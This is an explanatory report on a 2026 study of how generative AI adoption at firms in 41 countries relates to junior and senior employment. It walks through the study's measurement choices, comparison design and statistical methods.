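# AI adoption and junior and senior employment: the 2026 Stanford and King's College London study of 41 countries

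## The question, the study and the terms needed to read it

*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (2026), a working paper by the economists Bharat Chandar of Stanford University and Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London, examines what happens to a company's staff once it starts using generative AI. Generative AI is software that produces content such as text, computer code and images on request; ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is the best-known example. Labor demand is how many workers of each kind employers want. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where Chandar works, released the paper on 21 September 2026.

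Chandar and Klein Teeselink ask which workers a firm wants more of, and which it wants fewer of, when it adopts generative AI. They sort workers by rank, junior or senior, and by how much of their occupation's work AI can do. Firm-level results do not settle how AI affects employment across the economy, because a person one firm declines to hire may find work at another.

The data cover 41 countries from January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT's release, to March 2026. They consist of 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records (some news reports say "hiring records", which would mean something different). Chandar and Klein Teeselink identify companies that use generative AI by looking for postings for jobs that involve it.

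According to Bloomberg's account of the results, which Business Standard ran as *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026), senior employment rose by 6.7% at companies that adopted AI, while junior employment fell by 3%. The junior share at these companies, meaning junior employees as a percentage of all staff, fell by 1.9 percentage points.

### Stocks, flows and shares

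The number of people who work at a hospital on a given day is a stock, and the number who join during a month is a flow. In a large organization, the flow can change a lot while the stock barely changes, because the people who join in a month are few compared with those already there.

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, show that hiring can fall sharply while employment barely changes. They studied large firms that adopted GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. The average firm had about 8,000 employees and hired roughly 55 technical workers a quarter. Adoption cut that to about 39, a drop of 29%. But the 16 or so fewer hires equaled less than 0.2% of the firm's workforce, and Raymond and Dillon found no change in the total number of technical staff during the first year.

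With juniors and seniors there is a further complication, because people move from one group to the other. Leaving demotions aside, over any period:

- change in junior staff = junior hires − junior departures − promotions
- change in senior staff = senior hires − senior departures + promotions

If a company with 40 juniors and 60 seniors promotes three juniors, it has 37 juniors and 63 seniors, even though nobody has joined or left. Junior employment can therefore fall without layoffs or a hiring freeze, and senior employment can rise without outside recruitment. King's College London's notice, *AI adoption linked to increase in employment globally*, describes the result as recruitment into senior roles, but promotions would also raise senior employment.

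The same company shows the difference between a percentage and a percentage point. Its number of juniors fell from 40 to 37, which is a fall of 7.5%, because 3 is 7.5% of 40. Its junior share fell from 40% to 37%, which is a fall of 3 percentage points, because a percentage point is the unit for the difference between two percentages. Both figures are equally correct, but 7.5 sounds much worse than 3, and you can't convert one into the other without knowing the company's starting share.

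### Rank is not age

Chandar and Klein Teeselink use "junior" and "senior" to describe a job's level in a firm's hierarchy, not the worker's age. A 45-year-old who retrains and starts as an assistant accountant holds a junior job, and a 25-year-old who runs a team may hold a senior one. Most junior employees are presumably young, so grouping workers by seniority and grouping them by age overlap a good deal, but the groups can differ, especially in countries or trades where people change careers late.

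The distinction matters here because Chandar is also an author of the best-known study that sorts workers by age. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the American payroll company ADP, covering millions of workers up to June 2026. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of young people in other occupations. They found no comparable gap for experienced workers. The 19% figure and the fall in junior employment across 41 countries were published within weeks of each other, but they describe different groups of people. The 19% is also a gap between occupations, while the newer paper is about what happens inside companies that adopt AI.

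### What makes an occupation exposed

An exposed occupation is one in which current AI can do many of the tasks or speed them up. The think tank EIG (2025) places jobs that consist largely of standardized work with text at the most exposed end of its scale, and dancers and construction helpers, who hold tools and clean up building sites, at the least exposed end. EIG then divides occupations into five equal groups by exposure score, a common method. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, such studies usually rank occupations by how much AI is likely to affect them, then check whether jobs near the top fare differently from jobs near the bottom.

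Exposure describes what AI could do in a job, while adoption describes whether a firm uses it. A bookkeeper whose employer forbids chatbots works in an exposed occupation at a firm that has not adopted AI. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers task by task about their use of generative AI. They found that exposure scores explain some, but far from all, of the variation in use across occupations. In most occupations where anyone uses these tools, fewer than half of workers do.

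In an earlier study of Britain, announced by King's College London (2025), Klein Teeselink found that firms with highly exposed workforces had cut total employment by 4.5% on average and junior positions by 5.8%. Exposure here means that AI could do the staff's work, whether or not the firm used it. The 2026 paper studies adoption, meaning whether firms actually use AI.

### Estimates and their margins

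All the figures so far are estimates. If a pollster calls 1,000 voters and 52% of them support a candidate, her support among all voters may not be 52%, because another 1,000 voters would have given a slightly different result. The margin of error shows how far the poll is likely to be off by chance. For a poll of 1,000 it is about 3 percentage points either way, so the candidate may well be behind.

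Economists work out the margin from the standard error, a measure of how much an estimate would typically vary from one sample to the next:

95% margin of error ≈ 1.96 × standard error

Suppose a study estimates that a group's employment fell by 4%. If the margin of error is 1 percentage point, the plausible range runs from a 3% fall to a 5% fall, and the direction is clear. If the margin is 6 points, the range runs from a 10% fall to a 2% rise, and the study has not established that employment fell. The central figure of 4%, called the point estimate, is the same in both cases, and newspapers usually print only that figure.

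In their abstract, Chandar and Klein Teeselink write of "suggestive evidence" that total employment grew modestly, and of what their "point estimates suggest" about the occupations in which juniors work. They state the fall in the junior share without such qualifiers. Economists tend to use these qualifiers when the margin of error includes zero or comes close to it.

Even with 154 million records, chance can affect the results more than one might expect, because employees of the same company share a single decision to adopt AI. If a company with ten thousand employees happened to restructure in the year it adopted AI, all ten thousand records would reflect the restructuring. The margin of error therefore narrows with the number of separate companies that adopted AI, which is bound to be far smaller than the number of employees. The margin also doesn't account for mistakes such as misjudging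 which firms use AI, and more data would make the resulting estimate more precise without correcting it.

### Why the effect of AI is hard to isolate

Comparing staff at firms that use AI with staff at firms that don't would not isolate AI's effect, because the two groups differed before any of them had AI. Raymond and Dillon could see this in GitHub's own records of which customers bought the assistant and when. Early adopters were larger, hired more people each month before the product existed, and employed a higher share of technical workers. They also already had a lower share of juniors, so a simple comparison would have found a lower share of juniors at firms with AI even if AI had no effect.

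Other researchers have met the same problem, though adopters do not always look alike. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, found that Danish adopters were larger than other firms and had more people in exposed occupations. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that AI use was more common at younger and more productive firms. The MIT Sloan School of Management reports research in which a large increase in a firm's use of AI was associated with about 6% higher employment growth over five years. That figure alone cannot show whether AI made those firms grow, growing firms were more able and willing to buy AI, or both.

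Comparing the same firm before and after adoption does not solve this problem, because the period was difficult for technology workers everywhere. Among the firms in Raymond and Dillon's sample that never bought the assistant, the average monthly hiring rate fell by a third, from 2.7% in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. An adopter whose hiring fell by a third over those years would have done no worse than firms without the tool. A researcher needs to estimate what the adopting firm would have done had it not adopted. No data set contains that, so the estimate has to come from a well-chosen comparison. Chandar and Klein Teeselink compare the foreign affiliates of companies that adopted AI with similar affiliates of companies that did not. Bonin and colleagues instead compare each Danish firm's employment with the trend it was already following.

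Even with a perfect comparison, the effect of a new technology on employment would be hard to interpret because it can reduce demand for some work while increasing demand for other work. Bick and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, write that the tasks a technology performs tend to lose value in the labor market, while the complementary tasks it cannot perform tend to gain value. For example, if software at an accounting office drafts the routine entries that trainees used to draft, the office needs fewer hours of drafting. It also completes each client's books sooner and more cheaply, takes on more clients, and then needs more people who can check the software's work and explain the results to clients. Total staff might rise or fall, and the total would be a poor measure of how the trainees had fared.

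*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) found that AI replaced a good deal of human work at the level of single tasks but had only a modest effect on overall employment, because firms that adopted it became more productive and wanted more workers. Someone who saw only the overall figure would miss both effects. Chandar and Klein Teeselink built their model to separate these effects by splitting the change in a firm's demand for workers into a productivity effect, which all its workers share, and changes in task content, the set of tasks that each type of worker does.

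### Steps in judging the finding

To judge how far to believe that AI leads firms to favor senior staff, a reader needs to take roughly the following steps in order, because a mistake in an early step undermines the later ones.

1. Find out how the researchers decided which firms use AI and which jobs are junior. A firm that uses AI heavily and never mentions it in a job advertisement may end up on the wrong side of the comparison.
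2. Look at what they compared the adopters with, and ask what besides AI could have made the two groups drift apart.
3. Work out how big the effects are, in people as well as in percentages, and whether the headlines describe them correctly.
4. Ask for a mechanism. Why would the same software lead a firm to want more seniors and fewer juniors?
5. See whether the pattern holds from country to country or comes from a few of them.
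6. Set the result beside other studies of firms that adopted AI, some of which, like the Danish one, found adopters' employment falling behind.
7. Check it against ordinary jobs data, and against explanations that have nothing to do with AI.
8. Think through what fewer junior jobs would mean for how people start a career and learn a trade.
9. Only then decide how much of the claim the evidence can carry.

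## Identifying AI adopters and counting junior and senior staff

Staff records do not show whether a firm uses generative AI. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink infer this from advertisements for jobs that involve using it. If a bank advertises for someone to build a chatbot into its customer service, it is probably using the technology or about to start.

The abstract of the 41-country paper describes the measure in one sentence. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) describes a similar procedure for American firms step by step, with counts. The 41-country paper may use different rules, but anyone who works from job advertisements faces the same decisions.

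### From advertisements to a list of adopters

Economists were already using recruitment data to track AI before ChatGPT. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues combined the job histories of 535 million people with 180 million job advertisements to measure how much individual firms invested in AI. A firm that wants a new technology usually needs people who understand it, and has to describe them in its job advertisements. This reasoning is weaker for generative AI, because anyone can use a chatbot without a specialist's help.

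Hosseini and Lichtinger started with almost 199 million American job advertisements from September 2021 onward. The data came from Revelio Labs, a company that sells data on job postings and online professional profiles. The sample includes only firms with at least 20 new positions between January 2021 and March 2025, so it leaves out firms that hardly hired.

To find advertisements that describe real use of AI, Hosseini and Lichtinger searched for about 30 terms, such as "ChatGPT", "large language model" and "prompt engineering", plus product names like Copilot, Claude and Gemini. About 603,000 advertisements, or 0.3%, contained at least one. Some matches were irrelevant because Claude is also a first name and many companies mention their enthusiasm for AI in every advertisement. They therefore had a language model read the 603,000 and keep only those for jobs putting generative AI to use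 in the firm. This left about 132,000, roughly one in five of the keyword matches and one in 1,500 of all advertisements.

Even an advertisement that is about AI may be weak evidence of how the firm does its own work. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, looked for AI in job titles and found French employers seeking salespeople to sell AI products, and employers in several countries recruiting voice-recording contractors to produce training data for AI models. Firms that build AI also complicate the analysis, because their staffing may change with investment in the industry, regardless of how AI affects their own office work. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, counted 331,445 American advertisements for AI development roles in 2025. Hosseini and Lichtinger told their language model to exclude AI producers.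 The model still included some firms that install AI for other companies, and Hosseini and Lichtinger kept them, reasoning that such firms very likely use AI themselves.

How strict to be is a matter of judgment. Hosseini and Lichtinger's rule would probably exclude an advertisement for a marketing assistant that mentions drafting text with ChatGPT, because the assistant isn't being hired to bring AI into the firm. Chandar and Klein Teeselink's abstract refers to advertisements that "involve generative AI use", which could well include it. With a looser rule, researchers find more of the firms that use AI but also count more that only want to sound modern. Indeed Hiring Lab ignores the body of an advertisement for that reason, and concedes that even a title may mention AI to make the employer look innovative.

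Covering 41 countries also makes language a problem. Indeed Hiring Lab dropped Italy from its analysis because "ai", an everyday Italian word meaning "to the" or "at the", appears in many job titles. The countries in Business Standard's report include Brazil and Saudi Arabia, so the rules presumably had to work in Portuguese and Arabic too. Accuracy figures by language are worth looking for, since a classifier that performs well in English may miss many relevant advertisements in other languages.

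Researchers then have to match each advertisement to the firm that is hiring. Recruitment agencies advertise on behalf of other employers, so a careless match would count the agency as the adopter. Hosseini and Lichtinger removed the 1% of firms with the most advertisements per hire, after checking by hand that many of them were agencies. Multinationals are also difficult to match because a subsidiary may recruit under a local name. If the data do not link a foreign subsidiary to its parent, it could end up in the wrong comparison group.

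The last decision is when to count a firm as an adopter. Hosseini and Lichtinger do so from the date of its first qualifying advertisement. About 30 firms a month became adopters before 2023, compared with 456 in August 2023. By March 2025, 10,433 firms, or 3.7% of the sample, counted as adopters.

A one-advertisement rule is sensitive to classifier errors, especially at large firms. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts one advertisement in 10,000. A firm that places 100 a year then has a 1% chance of being wrongly counted as an adopter, while a firm that places 10,000 has a 63% chance. Requiring five advertisements would cut the large firm's chance to about 0.4%, but the small firm would have to mention AI in one advertisement out of 20 to count. Indeed Hiring Lab uses a threshold of five, but for job titles, not firms. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) instead measures the share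 of a firm's postings that mention generative AI. This share doesn't rise just because a firm posts more. But it doesn't give an adoption date, which a before-and-after comparison needs, and at a firm with ten advertisements, one mention moves the share from 0 to 10%.

### Surveys, purchase records and exposure scores

The obvious alternative is to survey firms. In the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 69% of firms were actively using AI. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary of the same survey by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that 41% use language models to generate text. Both figures are more than ten times the 3.7% that Hosseini and Lichtinger found through job advertisements. Part of the gap arises because the survey counts firms where use is light and the advertisements stop in March 2025. Still, many firms evidently use generative AI without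 recruiting anyone to introduce it.

Surveys can detect that quiet use, and Bonin and colleagues rely on an official one for Denmark. But the person who answers may not know what the staff do, "using AI" can mean many things, and researchers can't go back to 2022 to ask firms what they were doing then. The executives in the four-country survey averaged only an hour and a half of AI use a week, so a firm that reports using AI may use it very little.

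Purchase and usage records are better evidence of use, because they don't depend on anyone's memory or on what a firm wants applicants to think. Raymond and Dillon had such records for GitHub Copilot. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) uses OpenAI's internal data on ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for organizations, which show which employees use it, how intensively and for what tasks. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) uses payments to AI companies made through Ramp, a firm that provides company cards and pays bills. Among 21,559 American firms, the growth in employment after adoption came almost entirely from those that spent heavily on AI, a pattern that a yes-or-no measure of adoption would have hidden.

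The drawback is that one supplier's records cover only its own customers. A firm with no ChatGPT Enterprise account may be paying for Gemini, and an employee's use of a free account on a private phone does not appear in any company's financial records.

Researchers can calculate an occupational exposure score for any firm whose mix of occupations they know, even without information about whether it has adopted AI. A score based on the firm's staff in 2021 also cannot reflect decisions the firm made after ChatGPT appeared. But a high score does not mean that a firm uses AI. Lambert and Schindler (2026) also point out in *The Broken Ladder* that the occupations most exposed to generative AI are largely the ones that people can do from home, so an apparent effect of AI on juniors may be an effect of remote work.

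Job advertisements suit a study of 41 countries because researchers can collect them in much the same form across many countries and date each one. Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey had already analyzed hundreds of millions of postings from 39 countries, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). But AI adoption is harder to detect from advertisements in some countries and sectors than in others. Indeed Hiring Lab (2024) found that in every country it examined except the United States, many sectors had no postings that mentioned generative AI. A firm in such a sector would have counted as a non-adopter even if its staff were using generative AI.

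### What wrong labels do to the estimate

Identifying adopters from job advertisements will misclassify some firms. Some use AI without mentioning it in their advertisements, and others are counted as adopters but don't use it, perhaps because they never filled the post or gave up on the project. Hosseini and Lichtinger expect their own rule to miss real adopters more often than it wrongly counts other firms as adopters, which fits the survey figures.

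An invented example shows what this does to a comparison. Suppose that using AI reduces a firm's junior staff by 10%, that firms without AI see no change, and that the labels are partly wrong:

- Of the firms labeled adopters, 10% do not use AI. The group's average fall is 0.9 × 10 = 9%.
- Of the firms labeled non-adopters, 20% do use AI. The group's average fall is 0.2 × 10 = 2%.

The measured gap is 9 − 2 = 7, although the true effect is 10. In general:

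measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of "adopters" without AI − share of "non-adopters" with AI)

The 20% may be too low. If 41% of the firms in Hosseini and Lichtinger's sample used language models and they had labeled only 3.7% as adopters, almost 40% of the "non-adopters" would be users. A true gap of 10 would then be measured as about 6, even with no false adopters. This is only a rough estimate because it combines two samples from different dates. Firms that use AI quietly probably use it less, and would then differ less from firms that don't use it at all.

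If mislabeling is unrelated to how a firm's staff is changing, it shrinks the measured effect but doesn't create one when the true effect is zero. Economists therefore often treat random mislabeling as a reason to think the real effect is larger than the reported one.

Wrong labels can exaggerate Chandar and Klein Teeselink's estimate because it uses an instrument, meaning something that shifts adoption but affects employment only through adoption. This kind of estimate divides a difference in staffing by a difference in measured adoption. Suppose the instrument raises true adoption by 20 percentage points, but wrong labels make the rise look like only 14. The researcher then divides by too small a number, and a true effect of 7 comes out as 10. If the true effect is zero, wrong labels still leave the estimate at zero.

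Errors in identifying adopters do more harm when they are related to hiring, because they can produce an apparent effect where none exists. A firm that is recruiting places many job advertisements, any of which may mention AI, while a firm with a hiring freeze places none and so cannot be identified as an adopter. In a hypothetical group of 100 firms, all use AI to the same extent, and it has no effect on their staff. Half are expanding for unrelated reasons, and each advertisement has a 2% chance of mentioning AI.

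| | Expanding firms | Static firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of firms | 50 | 50 |
| Growth in staff | 10% | 0% |
| Advertisements per firm | 40 | 10 |
| Firms labeled adopters | 28 | 9 |
| Firms labeled non-adopters | 22 | 41 |

The 37 "adopters" grew by 7.6% on average and the 63 "non-adopters" by 3.5%. A researcher would report that AI adoption raises employment by about 4 percentage points, and more data would not correct this error.

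Hosseini and Lichtinger's sample allows a partial test of whether this happens in practice. Adopters are about five times as large as other firms, averaging 546 employees against 108, and hire about five times as many people, 30 a quarter against 6. They therefore hire at almost the same rate relative to their size. In this sample, the one-advertisement rule seems to favor large firms, but there is little sign that it favors fast-growing ones. However, these are averages over ten years, and the risk depends on what a firm was doing in the months around its first AI advertisement.

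The person a firm recruits to introduce AI is likely to be fairly experienced, so the advertisement that marks the firm as an adopter may also be for a senior job. One new head of AI raises senior employment by 5% at an office with 20 senior employees, which is most of the headline 6.7%, but makes no visible difference at a company with 5,000. This link is weaker if the advertisement comes from one country and the researchers count staff in another, as a comparison of foreign affiliates allows. To judge the finding about senior staff, readers need to know whether the senior count includes the AI recruits, and whether the two groups of firms were placing similar numbers of advertisements before adoption.

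Adoption dates can also be wrong. Firms may use AI before they advertise for anyone to manage it, or advertise long before they use it, and Hosseini and Lichtinger warn that their estimates around the adoption date are sensitive to both. Suppose a firm's junior staff falls by 1% a quarter from the day it starts using AI, and the advertisement appears three quarters later. Dating adoption from the advertisement leaves the first 3% out of the estimated effect and makes it look like an earlier decline, as if the firm had already been in trouble.

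The best check on the labels comes from 18.3 million job descriptions that workers wrote on their LinkedIn profiles, which Hosseini and Lichtinger searched for mentions of generative AI. By late 2024 the share that mentioned it had risen by about 3.5 percentage points at adopters and 0.7 at other firms, so the labels do pick out firms where more people work with AI. This evidence is not fully independent of the advertisements, because a specialist hired through an AI advertisement will naturally mention AI on their profile, and a few such people could account for some of the rise. Only about 42% of positions had any description to search. Hosseini and Lichtinger also used the descriptions to find adopters that the advertisements had missed, and their main result held.

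### Where the staff counts come from

To calculate a junior share, researchers need to know who worked at each firm in each month and at what rank. Chandar and Klein Teeselink's abstract mentions 154 million employment records but doesn't name a supplier. The records most likely come from online professional profiles. Klein Teeselink's earlier British study used LinkedIn profiles, according to King's College London, and payroll or tax records from 41 countries would be very hard to assemble in a common form.

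Each record in this kind of data usually represents one job, so one person can have several records. Hosseini and Lichtinger have about 161 million positions from roughly 66 million people, because their data go back to 2015 and most people have had more than one job since then. The newer paper's 154 million records may also come from far fewer people. Hosseini and Lichtinger had more records for the United States alone, so the 41-country sample must leave out a great deal, and which firms it includes matters more than its size.

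A profile lists each job with an employer, a title, a start date and an end date. Hosseini and Lichtinger calculate a firm's staff in a given month by counting the people whose job there began before that month and ended after it.

The count covers only people who keep a profile, and the share who do varies a lot by occupation. Hosseini and Lichtinger compared their data with three sets of official American statistics and found that managers and professionals were overrepresented, as expected. In a supermarket chain, the juniors counted may be mostly assistants at head office, with few shelf stackers. Findings about "junior employment" from such data are therefore mainly about junior office workers.

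The tilt causes limited error if it stays the same, because comparing changes over time cancels a constant bias. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that in the United States it was essentially unchanged between early 2021 and early 2025, with no break when ChatGPT appeared. If the 41-country records do come from profiles, the same test is needed for each country, since the use of profile sites may have been spreading in some of them during these years.

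People also update their profiles late. Someone who loses a job in March may not update their profile until they find another in September, and until then they still appear to work for the old employer. Someone who starts a first job may not create a profile for a year. The most recent months in the data are therefore the least reliable. Hosseini and Lichtinger downloaded their records in May 2025 and again in April 2026, about a year after the last month they study, to capture late updates. Chandar and Klein Teeselink's data run to March 2026 and their paper appeared that September, which left less than six months for late updates to the last months of data.

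The delay in updating profiles matters only if it differs between adopting firms and other firms, which it might. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's sample, 47% of juniors at adopting firms are in highly exposed occupations, compared with 22% at other firms. These are mostly desk jobs, and people in them may well update their profiles sooner. A simple precaution is to drop the last two or three quarters and see whether the result changes.

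Payroll records have neither problem, because an employer stops paying people when they leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used them for the United States, and Bonin and colleagues used a Danish register of every wage payment. But researchers can sort workers in payroll data more easily by age and pay than by rank.

### Deciding who is senior

A job title alone is a poor guide to rank. A "vice president" at an investment bank may manage nobody, and a "manager" may run a department or a single shop. Revelio Labs, whose seniority coding Hosseini and Lichtinger use, averages three scores for each position, one based on the job's title, firm and industry, one on the person's work history and one on their age. It uses the average to assign the position to one of seven levels: entry, junior, associate, manager, director, executive and senior executive.

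Hosseini and Lichtinger count the lowest two levels as junior and everyone from associate upward as senior. Their senior category ranges from employees one step above junior who manage nobody to the chief executive, and it covers 59% of staff at their adopting firms. If Chandar and Klein Teeselink divided staff at a similar level, much of the growth in senior employment could be in the middle ranks. Repeating the analysis with the dividing line one level higher would show whether it is.

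The score includes age, so it doesn't fully separate rank from age. If two people have the same title at the same firm, a 45-year-old is more likely to be counted as senior than a 23-year-old. A firm that stopped recruiting new graduates and gave the same jobs to older applicants could therefore show a falling junior share even though the jobs themselves hadn't changed. Whether this applies to the 41-country study depends on how its authors coded seniority.

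Title inflation can also raise the count of senior staff without adding any senior work. A firm that cannot afford pay rises may retitle its analysts "senior analysts", and employees who write their own profiles may give themselves more senior titles. This does not affect the comparison between adopters and other firms if it is equally common in both groups. But if it is more common among adopters, perhaps because they are rewriting job titles to include AI, it looks the same in the data as a shift in demand toward experienced people.

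If adopters were relabeling juniors as seniors, their senior staff would become less experienced on average, compared with seniors at other firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that experience moved almost in parallel at the two groups of firms, with a difference among seniors that they judged too small to affect their results. They also found no meaningful shift in how often words like "assistant", "manager" and "director" appeared in job titles at adopters compared with other firms. Relabeling is therefore an unlikely explanation for their American results.

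### Hired, promoted or retained

Senior employment can grow through recruitment, promotion or better retention. A firm that starts the year with 100 seniors, hires 12, promotes 8 juniors to senior roles and loses 20 seniors still has 100 at the end. It would have 106 if it hired 18, or promoted 14, or lost only 14.

Extra hiring, extra promotion and better retention all look the same in a count of senior staff, but they have different implications for workers. Extra hiring means openings for experienced people from outside. Extra promotion means juniors are moving up. Better retention may have little to do with what the firm wants, since people also stay where they are if other employers stop recruiting.

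Hosseini and Lichtinger use the profiles to count hires, departures and promotions separately. They count a hire when someone starts a position after working elsewhere or appears with a first job, a departure when a position ends and the person moves to another firm or lists nothing further, and a promotion when someone starts a new position at a higher level in the same firm. About 5% of positions overlap completely with another at the same firm, often because someone lists their whole time there as one job and a later role as a second. If the later role is at a higher level, the researchers treat the first job as ending when the later one starts and record a promotion.

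Each quarter, the average adopter in the study's sample promoted 2.4 juniors and hired about 30 people, roughly half of them into senior positions. Some of those promotions were only from entry to junior level, so at most about one in seven new seniors was promoted from within. The true share may be higher, because people may be less likely to update their profiles after a promotion than after moving to another company. Promotion rates rose slightly at adopters.

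Chandar and Klein Teeselink found that the junior share fell mainly because senior employment grew. That growth could have come from any mix of hiring, promotions and fewer departures. The paper would need separate figures for each to show that adopters want to recruit more experienced people.

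## Comparing foreign affiliates to isolate the effect of AI

Growing firms may both adopt AI and hire senior staff, so simply comparing adopters with other firms can produce an error as large as the effect being studied. In a hypothetical example, 200 firms each have 40 juniors and 60 seniors. Half win new business and hire 10 seniors each, which lowers their junior share from 40% to 36.4%, while the other half don't change. AI has no effect on staffing, but 60 of the 100 growing firms adopt it, compared with 20 of the 100 static ones. Three-quarters of adopters are therefore growing firms, compared with one-third of non-adopters. As a result, the junior share falls by an average of 2.7 percentage points at adopters and 1.2 at non-adopters. This gap of 1.5 points is due entirely to growth, and the fall in the 41-country study is 1.9 points.

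The bias can also go in the opposite direction. WICPA's *Research suggests jobs may be safer at companies that embrace AI* (2026), a summary of the study of Ramp's customers, reports that the companies that invested most in AI expanded entry-level hiring by 12%. Many adopters were fast-growing, venture-backed firms, and a start-up that has just raised money may well hire graduates with or without AI. Adopters also differ from other firms in how they are run. Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More than Just Plug & Play*, found that British firms that are good at setting targets are more likely to adopt AI.

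### Following a company abroad

Chandar and Klein Teeselink try to avoid this problem by looking at foreign affiliates, which are a company's branches or subsidiaries outside the country of its headquarters. If a German engineering group with an office in São Paulo adopts generative AI, its reasons probably have more to do with Germany than with that office. A São Paulo office of a similar group without AI gives an idea of what would have happened at the first office without adoption. Both offices face the same Brazilian wages, interest rates and supply of graduates, so a slump in Brazil should affect both and not distort the comparison.

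If the junior share falls from 30% to 27% at the first office and from 30% to 29% at the second, the estimated effect is:

(27 − 30) − (29 − 30) = −2 percentage points

Economists call this a difference-in-differences. It removes much of what could bias a comparison between the two headquarters. It doesn't remove the effects of anything else that happens to the whole German group around the time it adopts AI, and most doubts about the design concern such events.

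The abstract calls the control affiliates "comparable" but doesn't give the matching rules. Researchers usually require a control in the same country and industry, then choose the one closest in size, share of junior employees and recent growth. They then compare the two groups' averages and, as a rule of thumb, often accept differences of up to a tenth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely firms vary.

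Strict matching can leave some affiliates without a suitable comparison. A small country may have only three foreign-owned insurers, all of which belong to groups that use AI. The researcher must then either drop them or pair them with less similar firms, such as banks. The number and location of unmatched affiliates therefore matter, because a 41-country average may mainly reflect the countries large enough to have suitable controls.

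Suitable controls also become scarcer as AI spreads. A multinational may place thousands of job advertisements a year. If none had mentioned generative AI by 2026, the company may have been struggling or in an unusual business, and its affiliates wouldn't reliably show how adopters would have fared without AI. Companies that adopt a year or two later are probably more similar to early adopters, but they can serve as controls only until they adopt.

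### Reading an event study

An event study makes the same comparison for each period before and after adoption, which shows when the two groups began to differ. The abstract names the method without giving the equation. A standard version for quarterly data is:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₛₜ + Σₖ βₖDᵏᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

- Yᵢₜ is the junior share, in percent, at affiliate i in quarter t.
- αᵢ is a constant for each affiliate, called a fixed effect. It absorbs whatever doesn't change over time, such as a consultancy's habit of employing few juniors.
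- λₛₜ is a fixed effect for each quarter t in each combination s of country and industry. It absorbs whatever affects all such affiliates at once, such as a bad quarter for Brazilian banks.
- Dᵏᵢₜ equals 1 if quarter t is k quarters after affiliate i's company adopted AI, and 0 otherwise. Before adoption k is negative. For control affiliates Dᵏᵢₜ is always 0.
- βₖ is the estimate of interest. It gives the difference in junior share between adopters' affiliates and control affiliates k quarters after adoption, compared with the difference in the last quarter before adoption.
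- Σₖ means that the equation adds up the terms for every k except −1, the quarter that serves as the baseline.
- εᵢₜ is whatever the rest of the equation leaves unexplained.

Each fixed effect rules out certain rival explanations. If the 41-country paper used one fixed effect λ per quarter for the whole world, a slump in Brazil could be mistaken for an effect of AI whenever adopters had more affiliates there than the controls. No set of fixed effects in this equation removes a change that affects a single multinational when it adopts AI.

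Because companies adopt AI at different times, the equation can also give a wrong estimate by comparing later adopters with earlier ones. Suppose AI lowers the junior share by 1 percentage point a year, and company A adopts it at the start of 2023 and company B at the start of 2024. Both shares fall by 1 point in 2024, so comparing B with A shows no effect. Comparing each adopter only with affiliates of companies that have not yet adopted AI avoids this error.

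Readers of an event study usually look first at the estimates for the quarters before adoption. The two invented cases below show values of βₖ in percentage points.

| Quarters from adoption | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +4 | +8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case A | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.2 | −1.0 | −1.9 |
| Case B | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | −2.0 | −3.6 |

Case B ends with the larger gap but is not evidence of an effect, because the junior share at adopters' affiliates was already falling by 0.4 points a quarter relative to the controls before adoption and kept falling at the same rate afterward. In case A, the two groups moved together until adoption and then separated, as we would expect if AI had an effect.

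Flat early estimates show that the groups were on similar paths before adoption, but not that the paths would have stayed similar without AI. For example, if a new chief executive buys AI and removes a layer of junior jobs in the same quarter, the graph will look like case A.

Flat estimates before adoption can also miss an existing trend. Suppose each estimate has a margin of error of 1 point either way, and the junior share at adopters' affiliates is falling by 0.2 points a quarter for reasons unrelated to AI. At quarter −4, this gives an estimate of 0.6, well inside the margin. By quarter +8, it has produced a gap of 1.8 points, nearly all of the reported effect. If the researchers chose control affiliates for their similar staffing trends before adoption, that choice also partly explains why the early estimates are near zero.

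In an earlier study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gaps they found between young workers in AI-exposed and other occupations began before generative AI. They describe their results as early indicators, not causal estimates. The newer paper's abstract makes a stronger causal claim but doesn't mention the estimates for the period before adoption. The data start in January 2021, so a company that adopted AI in early 2023 has about eight quarters of these estimates, all from the unusual job market that followed the pandemic.

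### What the instrument adds

The São Paulo office may not adopt AI when its headquarters does. It may also adopt AI on its own, perhaps because the local manager plans to expand and wants both software and experienced staff. Comparing affiliates that use AI with those that don't would therefore repeat the original problem on a smaller scale.

An instrument is a variable that affects staffing only through adoption, so it can be used to isolate adoption that came from outside the office. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* uses an instrument that isn't named in the abstract. The obvious candidate in this design is adoption elsewhere in the company, most likely at headquarters.

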